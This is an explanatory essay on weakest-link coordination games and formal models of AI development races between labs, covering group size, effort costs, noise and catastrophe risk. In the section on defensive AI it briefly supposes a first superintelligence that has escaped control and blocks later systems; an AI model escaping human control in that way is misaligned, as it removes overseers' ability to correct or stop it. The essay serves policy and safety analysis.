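Marc Knez and Colin Camerer found that coordination worsened most when a third player joined a pair. They suggested that two players need to think only about each other's beliefs, while a third player forces everyone to consider what the others believe about one another. The groups of three in the low-cost session faced the same complication, but with c at 1/10, their effort still rose to the maximum. The third player mattered so much in earlier experiments at least partly because c was 1/2, so adding that player moved the group from the boundary between high and low effort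 to the low-effort side.

These experiments tested changes in c much more thoroughly than changes in n, which never exceeded 3. For larger groups, support for the nc rule comes mainly from experiments in which c was one half, so nearly every group was well above the boundary. A group of eight with c at 0.1 would be a more demanding test, since the theory predicts high effort despite the group's size.

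The results that the theory failed to predict suggest that errors fade as people learn and that early choices have a lasting effect. In groups of three with low effort costs, efforts went beyond the prediction and then stopped varying. Goeree and Holt also ran four sessions in which pay depended on the median of three efforts. The average ended at 157 instead of the predicted 150 when effort was cheapest, and at 113 instead of 130 when it was most expensive. One high-cost session with pairs began lower than the others and finished at 112, well below the predicted 126. A constant amount of noise should have kept choices spread out and made the starting point irrelevant.

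### Learning from the lowest effort

In Crawford (1995), in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, differences in players' beliefs interact with learning to determine where a group ends up. The model does not assume that the group is in equilibrium from the start. In the later version, a player's effort in each round is:

new effort = β × last round's minimum + (1 − β) × own last effort + a random shock

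The shocks represent strategic uncertainty. Players see the same results but interpret them differently, and the differences shrink as they learn to predict each other.

Without these shocks, the group's minimum would never change. Players above it would move part of the way down towards it, and nobody would go below it. In the large groups studied in 1990, the average student above the minimum also moved only part of the way down. But some went further than others, and a single student who went below the old minimum set a new one. The minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases where it was still above 1.

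Crawford compares this to a faculty meeting that can't start until everyone has arrived. Nobody likes waiting, so each member tries to arrive just before the last person does. Their guesses differ, so somebody is always later than expected, and the others come later next time. By the time they can predict each other well, they have settled on a late start that none of them wanted.

The model gives an approximate formula for the average effort at which a group settles. To the starting average, add β, times the total spread of players' efforts over all the rounds, times the expected lowest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 15 players the last number is −1.74. Crawford estimated a starting average of 5.45 and a β of 0.25 for the large groups, and judged the total spread to be at least 10:

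5.45 + 0.25 × 10 × (−1.74) = 1.10

This is very close to the actual outcome, although the total spread, which strongly affects the answer, was the hardest part to estimate.

Group size enters the formula through the expected lowest draw, which falls as the group grows. If everything else stayed the same, the formula would give a final average of about 3.3 for groups of three and 2.3 for groups of six. The decline is gradual, and each extra player lowers the average by less than the one before, whereas the prediction based on the potential changes abruptly at nc = 1. But the other numbers in the formula probably change with group size too. The model assumes that players ignore their own influence on the minimum, which is unrealistic, especially in a fixed pair.

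Crawford objects to quantal response equilibrium because it treats noise as permanent. In the experiments, disagreement usually died out, and a group could get stuck far from the logit equilibrium. The learning model accounts for this better, but researchers have to estimate its parameters from data for each kind of game. The potential function needs only n and c, so it is more useful for predicting outcomes in a new situation, even if it is less accurate about how groups reach them.

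### Rare mistakes over the long run

A third approach gives a more pessimistic answer, even for pairs. *Dynamic Behavior in Minimum Effort Coordination Games* (Riechmann, 2005) models players who match the group's previous minimum, except that each has a small probability, ε, of choosing an effort at random. When ε is close to zero, a group of any size spends almost all its time at the lowest effort in the long run, an outcome game theorists call stochastically stable.

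One mistake can lower the whole group's effort, because everyone then matches the new minimum. The group recovers only if all n players choose a higher effort by mistake in the same round. In a pair with ε at 1%, a given player makes a mistake in one round out of 100, but both do so together in only one round out of 10,000. The difference is greater in larger groups, but even two players eventually spend most of their time at the lowest effort.

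This alone can't explain why pairs do better in experiments, so Riechmann also calculated how long a group can expect to stay at high effort once it gets there. The table assumes that ε is 10% and that mistakes are spread evenly over the seven effort levels.

| Players | Chance that a group at 7 is still there next round | Expected number of rounds at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 6.2 |
| 7 | 53% | 2.1 |
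| 14 | 29% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 24% | 1.3 |

In an experiment of ten rounds, these differences matter more than the eventual outcome. But they depend on the assumption that a mistake is equally likely however much the player loses by it. When c is 0.1, a player at the common effort who goes one unit too low loses 0.9, while one who goes a unit too high loses only 0.1. In a logit equilibrium, players more often make the mistake that loses them less, so errors can raise a small group's effort. Goeree and Holt's pairs did raise their effort when c was low, which supports the logit assumption over Riechmann's.

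An hour-long experiment can't easily disprove a prediction about the long run, but there is also a theoretical objection to the prediction. Crawford cites a 1996 result by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who let the chance of a mistake depend on the group's current situation. With suitable chances, any of the equilibria can be the one that survives as mistakes become rare. The outcome therefore depends on which mistakes people make, and a model that treats all mistakes alike can't be used to determine that.

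### When vanishing errors favour high effort

Yi (1999) reached the opposite conclusion from Riechmann using another logit model in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*. In this model, as the noise vanishes, any finite number of players will all choose the highest effort, even when pay depends on the group's minimum effort.

The difference from the nc = 1 result comes from the payoffs. In the usual game, the cost is linear, so each extra unit of effort costs c. In Yi's version, players lose only if their effort differs from the group's minimum, and the penalty is quadratic:

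payoff = a × minimum − b × (minimum − own effort)² + a constant

Going twice as far from the minimum therefore costs four times as much, and a very small step above it costs almost nothing. Suppose all the players are considering a step of size δ. If everyone takes it, each gains aδ. If someone doesn't, those who did lose bδ². The step is worth taking if the chance that all the others take it is at least:

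bδ / (a + bδ)

Under quadratic payoffs with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the required chance is 33% for a step of 1 but only 3% for a step of 0.06, and it approaches zero as the steps get smaller. With linear costs, the required chance is the same for a step of any size. The effort cost of a very small step is effectively zero under quadratic payoffs, so nc is below 1 for any group.

Yi's result therefore requires both a quadratic penalty and the ability to raise effort in very small steps. It doesn't contradict Anderson, Goeree and Holt's finding, because players in the two models face different costs.

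Evidence from games with quadratic penalties is mixed. In the 1991 median game, which had only seven effort levels, groups usually stayed below 7, the level the limiting theory predicts. Yi attributes this discrepancy to the coarse steps between levels. In later experiments with 101 levels, 18 of 36 groups reached or were heading for the most efficient outcome, while only two fell to the lowest effort.

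Group size still seemed to matter. When pay depended on the second-lowest effort, four of eight groups of five succeeded, compared with two of ten groups of seven. These samples are too small to be conclusive, and none of the groups played the minimum game itself. But real players' errors are well above zero, so groups may not reach high effort in practice, even if groups of any size would do so as errors approach zero.

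Yi also considered players who ignore their own influence on the result, as people in a large group might. If pay depends on an effort ranked below the median but above the minimum, such players fall to the lowest effort as the noise approaches zero, despite the quadratic penalty. Each player aims for the effort that determines pay, and since most of the group is above it, most players adjust downwards.

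### What n, c and noise could mean for organisations

The experimenters set n and c and used many repeated choices to estimate the noise. Outside an experiment, someone would have to measure all three, and nobody has done so for AI labs.

The n in these calculations is the number of players who make errors independently, which may differ from the number of organisations. If ten labs rely on the same flawed safety test, they may all fail together, and the formulas for ten independent players would exaggerate the effect of group size. A researcher would therefore need to know how closely the labs' decisions and mistakes are linked, as well as how many labs there are.

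The effort cost, c, is even harder to estimate. Its numerator would include staff time, computing power and delay. Its denominator is what a lab itself would gain if the least careful lab became a little more careful, which depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the lab would lose from it. There is no record of such disasters to base an estimate on. Care also has no agreed scale like the efforts from 1 to 7, and c could differ between labs.

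The labs don't know each other's costs either, but that doesn't necessarily make them all cautious. *Coordinating under incomplete information* (Asheim and Yoo, 2007) shows that a minimum-effort game still has a highest and a lowest equilibrium when each player has private characteristics that are independent of the others'. Private information of this kind therefore can't by itself explain which equilibrium players will reach.

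Anderson and colleagues mention miscalculated payoffs, imprecise information, rules of thumb, curiosity and inertia as sources of noise. In an organisation, noise could also include a disagreement between departments or an instruction that staff misunderstood. Goeree and Holt estimated the noise parameter μ from 180 choices by students whose payoffs they knew exactly. A lab, by contrast, makes few comparable major decisions, many of them in private. Even when outsiders can see that a lab took too little care, they usually can't tell whether it made a mistake, faced a high cost or expected its rivals to be careless. These explanations correspond to different terms in the models and call for different remedies.

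How a lab's losses grow as it takes more care may be easier to study. If a lab can add a little testing, lose little by it, and see whether others follow, Yi's model fits better, because small steps in that model carry almost no risk. If more care means postponing a major release by months, the lab loses a lot with the first step, and the linear model is a better guide.

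## Is an AI development race a weakest-link game?

An AI development race is a weakest-link game only if the outcome depends mainly on the least careful lab and a lab that expects all the others to be careful prefers to be careful too. If the first condition fails, the other labs' precautions still affect the outcome when one lab is careless. If a lab would rather cut corners even when it trusts its rivals, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance alone can't solve.

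### Does the least careful lab decide the outcome?

Some models assume that the race is a weakest-link game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm, even if the slower country finishes first. The harm is no greater if both accelerate, so this is a strict weakest-link rule.

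Another possibility is that each lab has its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe. The world is then safe only if every lab avoids one, so the probability of safety is the product of each lab's probability of avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose five labs each have a 1% risk and a sixth has a 20% risk. The chance of no catastrophe is 0.99⁵ × 0.80, or about 76%. That chance rises only to 80% if the five careful labs reduce their risk to zero, but to 94% if the careless lab instead reduces its risk to 1%.

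The careless lab matters most here because it has the most risk to remove. Removing one percentage point of risk at a careful lab raises the chance of survival by 0.8 points, almost as much as the 0.95 points gained by doing the same at the careless lab. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the careful labs' improvement would not raise the chance of survival at all.

The strict rule would apply if all the labs faced the same hazard. Suppose controlling a very powerful system takes the same level of precaution at every lab, but nobody knows that level in advance. Every lab below it fails, so the least careful lab fails whenever any lab does. A third possibility is that only the first powerful system matters, because it can stop all later ones. The overall risk is then an average of the labs' risks, weighted by each lab's chance of finishing first.

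| How the risks combine | Chance of survival at the start | If the five careful labs reach zero risk | If the careless lab falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 76% | 80% | 94% |
| One shared hazard | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| Only the first system matters, and each lab is equally likely to build it | 96% | 97% | 99% |

Improving the careless lab helps most in all three cases. But if only the first system matters, a careless lab that is unlikely to finish first does little harm. If cutting corners gives it a 50% chance of finishing first, the starting chance of survival drops from 96% to about 90%.

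The way risks combine also affects how labs respond to each other. In the minimum-effort game, a player's extra effort is wasted if someone else does less. If the labs' risks are independent, extra effort keeps much of its value even when others do less. Suppose one of six labs can cut its own risk from 20% to 1%. If the other five are all at 1%, this raises the chance of survival by 18 percentage points. If one of the five is at 20%, the gain is still 15 points, and it falls to 6 points only if all five are at 20%.

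Now suppose each lab will take these precautions only if they add at least 10 points. As in a weakest-link game, everyone being careful is an equilibrium, and so is everyone being careless. But a lab would remain careful with two careless rivals and become careless only if there were three. With independent risks, the race is therefore closer to a threshold game, in which cooperation can survive a few defectors.

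Sometimes there is no weakest link. If six labs each have a 5% risk, the chance of survival is about 74%, and any one lab can raise it to 77% by eliminating its own risk. Many small risks can also outweigh one large one. With 30 labs at 1% and one at 20%, eliminating the risk at the 30 careful labs would raise the chance of survival from 59% to 80%, while bringing the careless lab down to 1% would raise it only to 73%. Less severe harms, such as faulty products that hurt only a lab's own customers, add up across labs in much the same way.

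The first condition is therefore most plausible when one lab could cause a catastrophe alone and labs differ widely in how careful they are. Nobody has measured the labs' risks or how closely their failures are linked, so the figures here only illustrate how the different rules work.

### Would a lab be careful if its rivals were?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied this question with a two-player race. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also has a higher payoff in each round, whatever the other player does. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each.

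Choosing Unsafe exposes a player to a setback that wipes out everything they have earned in the race, but only if they win or tie. The probability of a setback is a fixed maximum, r, times the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

If players can only be always Safe or always Unsafe, these are the expected earnings for the whole race:

| Own strategy | Other player is always Safe | Other player is always Unsafe |
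|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − r) | 68 × (1 − r) |

When r is below about 0.515, an Unsafe player earns more than 59 against a Safe one, so racing is the only equilibrium. Between 0.515 and about 0.921, each player does best by matching the other, so both outcomes are equilibria. Above 0.921, a player does better by being Safe even against an Unsafe rival, so safety is the only equilibrium.

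The second condition for a weakest-link game therefore holds only when the risk is high enough. In the middle range, the better choice still depends on how much a player trusts its rival to be Safe. With r at 0.6, a player facing a Safe rival earns 59 by being Safe and 48.6 by being Unsafe, but a player facing an Unsafe rival earns 5.4 by being Safe and 27.2 by being Unsafe. Being Safe therefore earns more on average only if the rival is at least 68% likely to be Safe. With r at 0.9, that threshold falls to 3%.

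This result depends on allowing only two strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han added two more, one starting with Safe and one with Unsafe, that then copy the opponent's last move. Always choosing Safe is then no longer an equilibrium at any risk level they tested. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival, and Safe from then on, finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with r at 0.6, this brings a setback risk of only about 7%, so a lab can be tempted to skip safety once.

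The experimenters also had people play the game online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants in 172 pairs, with each participant playing a company. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Equilibrium with two strategies | Equilibrium with copying added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
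| 60% | 105 | 56% | Either | Unsafe |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | Either | Start Safe, then copy |

People responded much less to the risk than the theory predicts. The experimenters had planned to compare a 60% risk with a 90% risk, and found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often. The participants' general attitude to risk, which the experimenters measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices.

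The best predictor of a participant's choice was the other player's last move. If that move was Unsafe, the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next were more than twice as high. Participants who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, though the evidence for this is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn that the results don't establish cause and effect. Still, matching a rival's Unsafe move is what one would expect from people who are unsure whether the rival would return their restraint.

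The prize was only £2, and participants read in the instructions that they were competing for "technological supremacy", which may have encouraged them to race. The game also leaves out the shared danger that would make AI development a weakest-link problem, since a setback harms only the player who took the risk. A player whose rival chooses Unsafe can avoid all danger by staying Safe and losing the race.

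If the danger were shared, so that a setback for the winner wiped out both players' earnings, a Safe player with an Unsafe rival would earn 5.4 × (1 − r), which is always less than the 68 × (1 − r) from being Unsafe too. Mutual racing would therefore remain an equilibrium however high the risk, and the range in which safety is the only equilibrium would disappear. The lower threshold would stay at 0.515, so shared danger could still make mutual restraint stable.

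### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In Abraham and colleagues' model, whether it is one depends on how the advantage of finishing first compares with the shared downside of acceleration.

Let A be the value of finishing first, B the value of finishing second, and x the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain exceeds the shared cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, the cautious and reckless outcomes are both equilibria.

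For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, accelerating alone is worth 20. With a shared cost of 10, each country should accelerate even if it trusts the other to hold back. With a shared cost of 30, a country that trusts its rival earns 60 by keeping to the baseline and 50 by accelerating, so it should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. That fraction is 20/30, what a country gives up by being careful divided by what it gains when both are careful, and it corresponds to the effort cost c in the minimum-effort game. The second condition for a weakest-link game amounts to c being below 1.

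*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each side chooses either to build it or to pause. If W is the gain from winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and q the chance that the builder causes a catastrophe, then building alone is worth (1 − q) × W − q × D, while a mutual pause is worth zero. So if the other side pauses, pausing is better when q is above W / (W + D).

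The essay partly responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. By the essay's formula, that is true only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

These thresholds apply to a side that is certain its rival will pause. If losing is as bad as winning is good, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, a side that puts q at 12% needs to be 81% sure that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. If it puts q at 20%, it needs to be 44% sure. A risk just above the threshold makes an agreement possible but leaves it very fragile.

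Labs also disagree about q. The essay reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of a disaster at 10% or more. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the chance isn't zero, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said it is probably not negligible. One lab may therefore be in a stag hunt while its rival, which considers the danger small, is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the outcome depends on the least careful lab, that rival alone can act as a spoiler.

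Others argue that how labs behave doesn't show what is good for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Their hurry doesn't show that the horses contain treasure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing raises the risks by leaving less time for caution, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a model that treats the danger and the rival's plans as fixed makes racing look better than it is.

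The opposing view is that the prize for leading is large enough to restore the temptation to defect. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a competitor months behind might never catch up, so any agreement would be unstable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) supports this view with a model in which two players decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. Each player suffers the same loss from a failure whoever deploys first, so that loss cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting the rival do so.

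In the two-country example, if the rival is going to accelerate anyway, accelerating is worth 20 more than holding back, whether the shared loss is 30 or 3,000. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He therefore expects smaller disasters not to slow the race, since they leave the prize intact.

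But the cancellation assumes that somebody will deploy. If both sides can hold back, one side's restraint helps to prevent a catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, while his model describes one already under way. Their disagreement is therefore largely about what each side can expect of the other. In a weakest-link game, the belief that there is a race can be self-fulfilling. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warn that Americans' belief in a race could start one.

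The size of the prize matters in both accounts, and an agreement could change it. If the winner in the earlier example gave 20 of its 100 to the loser, accelerating alone would be worth 10 instead of 20, and a shared cost of 15 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. Tan recommends sharing the prize and making whoever causes a disaster liable for it. Liability would have to equal the total loss of both players, and it's unclear who could collect it after a catastrophe. Tan responds that the threat could still deter developers because they can't know in advance how bad a failure will be.

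Players may have options besides racing and restraint. In a model of the United States and China, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. A careful country then has to trust its rival both to be cautious and to leave its projects alone.

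The second condition is therefore plausible for labs that think a catastrophe is likely and would lose little by coming second. It probably fails for labs that see little danger or expect the winner to take everything, and a real race could easily include both kinds of lab.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more players can also cause harm even when nobody is selfish or distrustful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, but each has to estimate whether the action would do good. If it is harmful, the member who most overestimates its value may go ahead. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did so, thinking they would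 do little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N members has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the members' errors in judging the action are normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the harm. A single member then goes ahead 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is about 50% with four members and 82% with ten. Rendall and colleagues apply this to AI, where even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome.

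This resembles a weakest-link game because one member can decide the result for everyone. But the cause is one member's mistake, not strategic uncertainty, so it can happen even when the members trust each other completely.

Knowing that other labs are careful therefore does not help when a lab sincerely believes its dangerous system is safe. Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing evidence, deferring to the group, or demanding a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one of their examples, the benefit a member should require almost doubles when the group grows from two to four. As groups grow, sensible players facing the unilateralist's curse become more cautious, whereas players in a weakest-link game tend to make less effort.

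The curse can also work in reverse. When an initiative needs everyone, one member who wrongly thinks it harmful can block it. If an AI treaty required every state to ratify it, a state with no wish to race might still refuse because it misjudged the treaty.

The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. Acting alone has often turned out well. But history includes no unilateral act that ended civilisation, so it offers little evidence about whether labs should defer to each other when a mistake could be irreversible.

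### When the best effort matters more

AI could also protect people from other AI. A lab might use a powerful system to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, or to detect a new disease early. If everyone can use the result, the outcome may depend more on the best defence than on the least careful lab, which is closer to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule than to weakest link.

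In the earlier example of five labs at 1% and one at 20%, if one lab developed a defence that stopped half of the catastrophes the careless lab would otherwise cause, the chance of survival would rise from 76% to about 86%. If the defence stopped nine in ten, the chance would reach 93%, almost as high as if the careless lab had become as careful as the others. The defence would work without the careless lab's cooperation.

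Rendall and colleagues note that several writers have recommended developing AI that favours defenders, and that this may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do. But other analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them design biological weapons. A defence also has to be ready in time, because a better system built a month after the first superintelligence is no use if the first has escaped control and can block everything that comes later.

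Defence can also become a reason to race. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay far enough ahead that it could slow down for safety when necessary. This works only if it does slow down, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government cares enough about safety to do so. A rival that shares this doubt has reason to speed up, which shrinks the lead that was supposed to give the United States time for safety work.

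## What happens to safety when more labs join the race?

Adding a lab to a race gives the others one more rival to trust. It also changes how much each lab gains by cutting corners, so safety can fall even when every lab knows exactly what the others will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) was the first formal model of this effect. The strength of the effect varies across later models, and in one of them it reverses.

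### The first model

In the model, n labs compete to build the first powerful AI. Each starts with a random capability between 0 and m and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A lab's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A lab values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h measures the hostility between labs. If h is 0, the lab doesn't care who wins, and if h is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

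Suppose no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own. Giving up a little safety then raises a lab's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters only if that lab wins, which happens one time in n, so each lab has less to lose by cutting corners as more labs join. In equilibrium, the chance of a disaster is 1 − m/(hn), or zero if m is at least hn. When m and h are both 1, the chance is 50% with two labs, 80% with five and 90% with ten.

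Armstrong and colleagues also considered labs that know only their own capability and labs that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with h set to 0.5. Dropping all precautions helps a lab as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest when m is 1, and as much as a sixth of that increase when m is 6.

| What each lab knows | m | Chance of disaster, two labs | Chance of disaster, five labs |
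|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 6 | 8.1% | 18.7% |

More labs usually mean more danger, except when labs know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Five labs are then safer than two, because only labs with low capability take risks, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more labs.

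The risk is lowest when the labs know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's, the leader cuts corners on safety when the second lab is close behind, which is more likely when there are many labs. Labs that publish their test results are probably closest to this second case, so they may not benefit much from the lower risk in the first.

### When any lab can cause the disaster

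In this first model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careless lab that loses does no harm. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead made the danger depend on the least careful lab, as in a weakest-link game, and found that two is the worst number of competitors.

In Polborn's model, each lab chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A catastrophe occurs if the loosest lab's limits pass a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, looser limits give a lab a better chance of winning a prize. A lab with tighter limits than its loosest rival gives up some of that chance without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all the labs choose the same limits.

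A lab that sets looser limits than every other lab raises its own risk of destruction by an amount that hardly depends on how many rivals it has. Its gain from doing so shrinks as rivals are added, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the opposite answer because, in it, more rivals reduced what a lab lost by being careless and left the gain unchanged.

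For example, suppose that a lab's chance of winning is proportional to how loose its limits are, that the risk of catastrophe rises in the same way, and that the gain from winning is half the loss from a catastrophe. Polborn's formula then gives a chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium of 9.1% with two labs, 8.7% with three and 4.1% with ten.

The result assumes that the new labs are no more eager to win than the existing ones. This matters because the most reckless lab alone determines which limits can last. If a third lab joins that values winning as much as avoiding a catastrophe, the risk rises from 9.1% to 14.3%. A race with more labs is more likely to include one like this.

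The comparison also covers only the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by every lab is another equilibrium, however many labs there are, because one lab's restraint achieves nothing if another lab shows none. When a small technical lead is enough to decide the race, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium.

### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Polborn later co-wrote a model in which more labs do increase the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each lab divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

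If more labs divide the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Merging labs would have the opposite effect. This comparison leaves out the money and computing power that a new lab often brings with it.

When the number of labs passes a critical level, a lab's expected value from reaching AGI goes from positive to negative, yet the labs still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a lab whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

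Suppose winning is worth 100 to a lab, a catastrophe costs every lab 300, and whoever finishes first has a 30% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20 on average, so the lab would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the lab faces the same danger without the prize, and its average result is −0.3 × 300 = −90. It therefore races to improve that result from −90 to −20. With these payoffs, winning has a positive average value only if the risk is below 25%, and each additional lab raises the risk.

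This would explain why the heads of some labs warn about the dangers of AGI while spending billions to build it. They could sincerely want rules for the whole industry and still see no benefit in stopping alone.

Giving every lab more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of labs. Extra resources raise the chance of a catastrophe when the number of labs is above the critical number, but lower it when the number is below, because labs can then do more safety work while also developing faster. Limiting labs' access to computing power could therefore make a race between a few labs more dangerous and a race between many safer.

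Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project to the race can improve the outcome in some circumstances. UChicago Harris describes this project as a government-sponsored lab that puts safety before speed and encourages private labs to be more careful.

### How much danger must a month's delay remove?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses assumed numbers to estimate how fast labs would race. The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5% of the lab's computing power, and the rest serves customers.

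Safety knowledge accumulates over time and makes later systems less dangerous. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything.

Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). Each lab compares the hazard that a month's delay would remove with what the delay would cost. In equilibrium, a racing lab accepts another month only if the reduction in hazard is at least:

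Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps a lab win the commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.
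- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The remaining value goes to the labs equally, whoever wins.

The reduction in this formula is the total if every lab delays by a month. If only one of the N labs delays, the reduction is 1/N as large.

If three labs are level and π is one half, arriving a month sooner gains a lab 0.25% because it receives its payoff earlier. Its chance of winning the prize also rises from 33.3% to 35.0%, which adds 2.5% to the value of its stake. A month's delay would give up both gains, or 2.75% in total. Since the lab's own work causes only a third of the industry's hazard, the reduction across all three labs has to be three times as large, or about 8.3%, before the delay is worthwhile.

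Under a common rule, all the labs would delay together, so none would fall behind, and the whole reduction in hazard would count in the decision. The only loss would be the 0.25% from discounting. A racing lab therefore needs 33 times as much safety to justify a month's delay as it would under a common rule.

Gan calls this required reduction a hurdle. It has three parts, and two of them grow with the number of labs:

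| Labs | Discounting, r | Shared hazard, (N − 1)r | Contest for the prize, κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 9.6% | 10.6% |

The shared-hazard part grows because each lab creates a smaller fraction of the total danger and so ignores more of the benefit of slowing down. The contest part grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. The prize's share of industry value, π, falls from 60% with two labs to 43% with four, but too slowly to offset the extra rivals.

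A higher hurdle leads to faster development:

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four labs, spending on capability reaches its limit of 95%, since the model reserves the other 5% for safety. A fifth lab raises the hurdle again, but no lab can spend more on capability, so the risk stays at 81%.

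### What the numbers depend on

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The middle row is therefore an input, and only the differences between it and the other rows are results.

Nobody has measured κ, and an error of a factor of two in it would change the risk about as much as adding or removing a lab. For three labs, halving κ lowers the risk to 49%, slightly below the table's figure for two labs, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%, the same as the figure for four.

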